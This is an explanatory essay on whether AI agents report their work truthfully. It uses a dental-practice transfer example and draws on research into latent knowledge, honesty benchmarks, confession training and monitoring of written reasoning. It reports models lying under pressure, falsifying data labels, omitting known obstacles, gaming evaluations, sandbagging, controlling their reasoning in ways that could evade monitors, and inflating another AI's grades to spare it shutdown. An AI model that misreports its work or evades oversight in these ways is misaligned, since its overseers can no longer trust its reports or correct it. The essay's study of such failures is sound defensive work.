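An obedient agent stops when told to, but someone has to know there is a reason to stop it. According to METR, none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 alerted a human, so nobody could order them to stop until people noticed the attack some other way.

Suppose the dental practice's agent moves a batch of records every night, and the transfer goes wrong on 10 nights in 100. If the agent reports the fault the next morning in 6 of those cases, the manager can correct those 6. In the other 4 she has no reason to give an order, so the agent's obedience makes no difference. A report of success should still lower her estimate of the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4, because the agent reports success on 94 mornings in 100 and only 4 of those follow a bad night.

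Under American agency law, an agent must keep its principal informed of facts material to the work, a duty separate from obedience. Cheong and colleagues point out that people who delegate to AI agents also expect honest reports from them. They doubt that AI agents can fulfil this duty, because disclosure requires an ability to examine oneself, which they think AI agents lack.

### Four ways for a report to fail

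One night the agent has to copy 12,000 records, and 40 of them never arrive. In the morning the manager reads "All records transferred."

The agent may not know that 40 records are missing, perhaps because the new database accepted every record and dropped some later without returning an error. Or it may be wrong about its own work because it checked last week's copy and mistook the result for tonight's. It may also have seen 40 error messages and written something it didn't believe. Even a true report can mislead her. "I transferred 11,960 records and every one passed the check" omits the 40 she needs to hear about.

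A better check would give the agent the information it lacks, which a penalty for lying would not do. Calibrated confidence would help with honest mistakes, because an agent that was only 70 per cent sure of the transfer could tell her so.

Capable models still misjudge their own work. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing research. Models can also mislead by omission. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models that recommended products under instructions from a business. Most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship without explicitly lying.

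Asking a model how it would behave doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves, based on abstract descriptions of situations, with what they then did. The correlation was 0.04 for direct questions and 0.22 when the model had to choose between two situations. Models also understated their harmful behaviour. Questions about a generic model predicted a model's behaviour better than direct questions about the model itself, with a correlation of 0.16.

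### Rewarding good news

Training can produce false reports even if nobody wants them. Suppose a developer trains the agent on the manager's ratings. A report of success earns 1 if she finds no fault and 0 if she does, and an admission of failure earns 0.2. If she detects a share $d$ of false reports, then after a failed transfer a false report earns an average of

$$1 - d$$

This is more than 0.2 unless she catches at least four false reports in five. Below that rate, training strengthens false reports.

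If she gave 0.9 for admitting failure, she would need to catch only one false report in ten. But the higher score would also weaken the agent's incentive to do the work. Suppose the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time when it tries. Trying and reporting honestly would score $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$ on average, while doing nothing and admitting it would score 0.9. The agent would gain only 0.07 by doing the work, compared with 0.56 under the old ratings.

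An agent also needs a way to admit failure. In the Manager Coercion Bench experiments, two models almost stopped making false reports once they had that option.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The manager can eventually discover a missing record, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider cases where a human checker might never discover the truth. They imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

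Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't have forecast what the camera would show. The problem is getting the system to report the tampering.

An obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has represented into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

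Let $k(x)$ be the translator's answer in case $x$, and $h(x)$ the human checker's. Training rewards agreement with $h(x)$, and wherever the checker can judge correctly,

$$k(x) = h(x)$$

The direct translator and the human simulator therefore both get perfect scores when the training labels are correct. Their answers differ only when the checker would be fooled, which is when she most needs the truth. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If checkers mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos, it copies their mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990.

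The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the camera shows a diamond whatever happens, a human simulator will keep answering "yes", while a direct translator's answers will depend on whether the diamond is there. Developers could reward answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

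The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose the diamond is gone in 200 of 1,000 reassuring videos, and a person watching any of them would estimate a 5 per cent chance that it was gone. The reporter answers "gone" in 50 videos, using the internal state to choose them effectively at random. About 10 of those answers will be right, and the reporter will miss about 190 thefts. Its answers vary with the internal state, as the reward requires, but people learn nothing from them that they couldn't learn from the video. Preferring simple, fast reporters won't exclude it either if simulating a person is much simpler than translating, because the simulation is still simpler with a lottery added.

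This shows that the remedy can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and they model the predictor as a tidy network of variables and probabilities. They accept that real systems are messier but doubt that this makes honest reporters easier to train. They think extra cameras are sensible but may not be enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

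### Honesty and accuracy in the MASK benchmark

Many tests described as measuring honesty actually measure knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates the two by comparing the truth $T$, the model's belief $B$ and its statement $S$. A model is inaccurate if $B \neq T$. It lies if $S \neq B$ and it intends the receiver to believe $S$.

The poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. A model that believes it was 9 per cent and reports that figure is inaccurate but honest, whereas a model that correctly believes it was 11.4 per cent but writes 4 per cent in a press statement is lying.

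Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. They used 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie and some neutral questions about the same fact. They asked for the belief three times, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. Another language model extracted the answers, and a program compared them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and situations that encourage a model to stand by an earlier false statement.

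Among ten widely used models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. The remaining examples were lies, evasions, refusals or cases where the model had no clear belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that differences in honesty probably come from how developers design and fine-tune their models.

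These models date from early 2025 or before. The prompts were written to provoke lies, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. The automated verdicts matched human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150. The benchmark excludes lies of omission by design, so the report about 11,960 records would pass.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score a model's honesty separately from its work. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the dental practice's agent falsely reported a complete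 transfer, it would keep the reward for that report and could earn another by admitting that the report was false.

A model might learn to fool the second judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier than lying convincingly. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a programming problem's tests honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling them by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, so admitting it earns more reward on average as long as the judge confirms the admission more than half the time.

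OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

In several sets of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8 per cent if the model broke them half the time, and 44 per cent if it broke them 10 per cent of the time. Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were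 ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore works much better on lies and omissions than on honest errors.

In a later experiment with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that models that had misbehaved were more likely to admit it outright and less likely to say they were unsure, except in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Most of the apparent failures to confess in that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to avoid a score that would block its release. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not mention a problem nobody asked about.

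Other researchers train the reporter separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the persona can't make that work worse. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examined models that had picked up a general habit from narrow training examples, such as claims that the moon is made of cheese. The model trained on those claims described its general habit of giving false information in 420 of 500 responses with the paper's method, and in none with a rival method. The rival method did better on another habit.

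### Reports on finished work

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

A researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the related email. Ash had no function for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its email program, announced "Email account RESET completed" and lost access to its mail. It hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone, and resetting an email program doesn't necessarily delete anything from the server. More generally, Shapira and colleagues found that some agents reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible.

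The announcements don't show whether an agent was lying or mistaken, and Shapira and colleagues make no claim about what the agents believed. The difference hardly matters to the person who wanted the secret deleted. They designed the study to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how common they are, and their set-up didn't follow the software's security advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on this kind of failure. On coding tasks selected to tempt a model into misrepresenting its work, for example by claiming a check it never ran, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search function that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

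The evaluation group Apollo Research found a larger difference in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. When asked follow-up questions, though, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rates, because in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested.

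Agents that make fewer false claims may still leave problems out of their reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that these newer models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

Apparent success is also a poor substitute for a truthful report, because a model can score well without doing the task. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models did this by exploiting gaps in the scoring. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't measure honesty, since a model could cheat and then say so.

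### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Another model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, which is useful because actions alone often don't reveal their purpose. For example, a model may give wrong answers on a test because it is failing on purpose or because the test is too hard. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

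The model's reasoning may still leave out what influenced its answer. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds Astra gave in its reasoning seemed independent of that opinion. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less informative than Sol's overall, mainly because it was shorter and often lacked the evidence a monitor would need. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer.

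Astra is also better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling how it writes its reasoning, an ability that a model could, in principle, use to mislead. OpenAI asked the models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

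This is mostly evidence about ability, because Astra evaded monitors mainly when OpenAI instructed it to. In one sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that saw its reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who fears that Astra is already covertly underperforming on safety work.

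Less informative reasoning makes other results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating success, in 13.6 per cent of them for Astra and 19.5 per cent for Sol. But it judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, so Astra's rate could be lower partly because it wrote down less of its reasoning.

### Bad news that passes through layers

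Suppose the practice belongs to a large group, and a subordinate notices that 40 records are missing. Its message has to pass through four layers of agents before it reaches a person. If each layer passes on bad news with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the message gets through with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If each of four layers passes on 90 per cent of the bad news it receives, about a third never reaches the person at the top. For 90 per cent to reach the top, each layer would have to pass on about 97.4 per cent.

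Silence therefore means less at the top than at the bottom. If 10 per cent of transfers go wrong and the person hears of no problem, the chance that there was one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.34}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.34} \approx 0.037$$

With only one layer it would be about 0.011.

The layers may not be independent. If all four run on one model and use the same rule about what is too minor to mention, the other three may pass on everything the first reports, so that 90 per cent of bad news reaches the person at the top. But the missing 10 per cent would be the same kinds of problem every time, and that person might never learn that such problems exist.

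Agents also shorten messages as they pass them on. In Moonshot's system, each subordinate sends back a single message, so "40 X-rays may be missing, but I couldn't open the archive to check" can easily become "transfer complete, minor issues". The next layer can't restore the detail. An agent may even deliberately report better results than it found, as models did when they inflated another AI's grades to save it from shutdown.

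A direct line to a person can help more than a slightly better reporting chain. If the subordinate can also alert a person directly, and this works half the time regardless of what happens in the chain, the chance that the news gets through rises from 66 to about 83 per cent.

### Checks that need less honesty

The manager has several ways to find out about the 40 records, and they depend on the agent to different degrees.

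| Source | What it can tell her | Does it depend on the agent's honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | What the agent chooses to tell her | Yes |
| A confession | Which instructions the agent thinks it broke | Yes, though training rewards honesty separately |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent may have acted as it did | Partly, since the agent writes it |
| A log kept by the database | Which commands ran and what errors came back | No, if the agent can't edit it |
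| The two databases | Whether the records arrived | No, if the agent can't alter what she sees |
| An independent checker | Whether the result meets a standard | No, but it depends on the checker's honesty |

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* recorded their activity in files they could modify, so those records deserved no more trust than the agents' messages. A log that the database writes itself is better evidence, but it shows only that a command ran without an error. The command may still have failed to do what the manager wanted.

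With access to both databases, she could check a random sample of the 12,000 records. A sample of 100 would include at least one of the 40 missing records only about 28 per cent of the time, and she would need a sample of about 900 to raise this to 96 per cent. She could instead count the records in each database, which takes seconds and always reveals the gap. She can do this only because she already has some idea of what might go wrong.

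An independent checker should compare the databases before it reads the agent's report, so that it doesn't simply adopt the agent's conclusion. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistake. A checker rewarded for agreeing with the agent has the same incentive to report good news.

Better security also can't ensure that the manager understands what she can access directly. She can see that 11,960 is less than 12,000. But if she wants to know whether the new database's encryption is sound, she can open the agent's code and may still have to ask the agent what it means.
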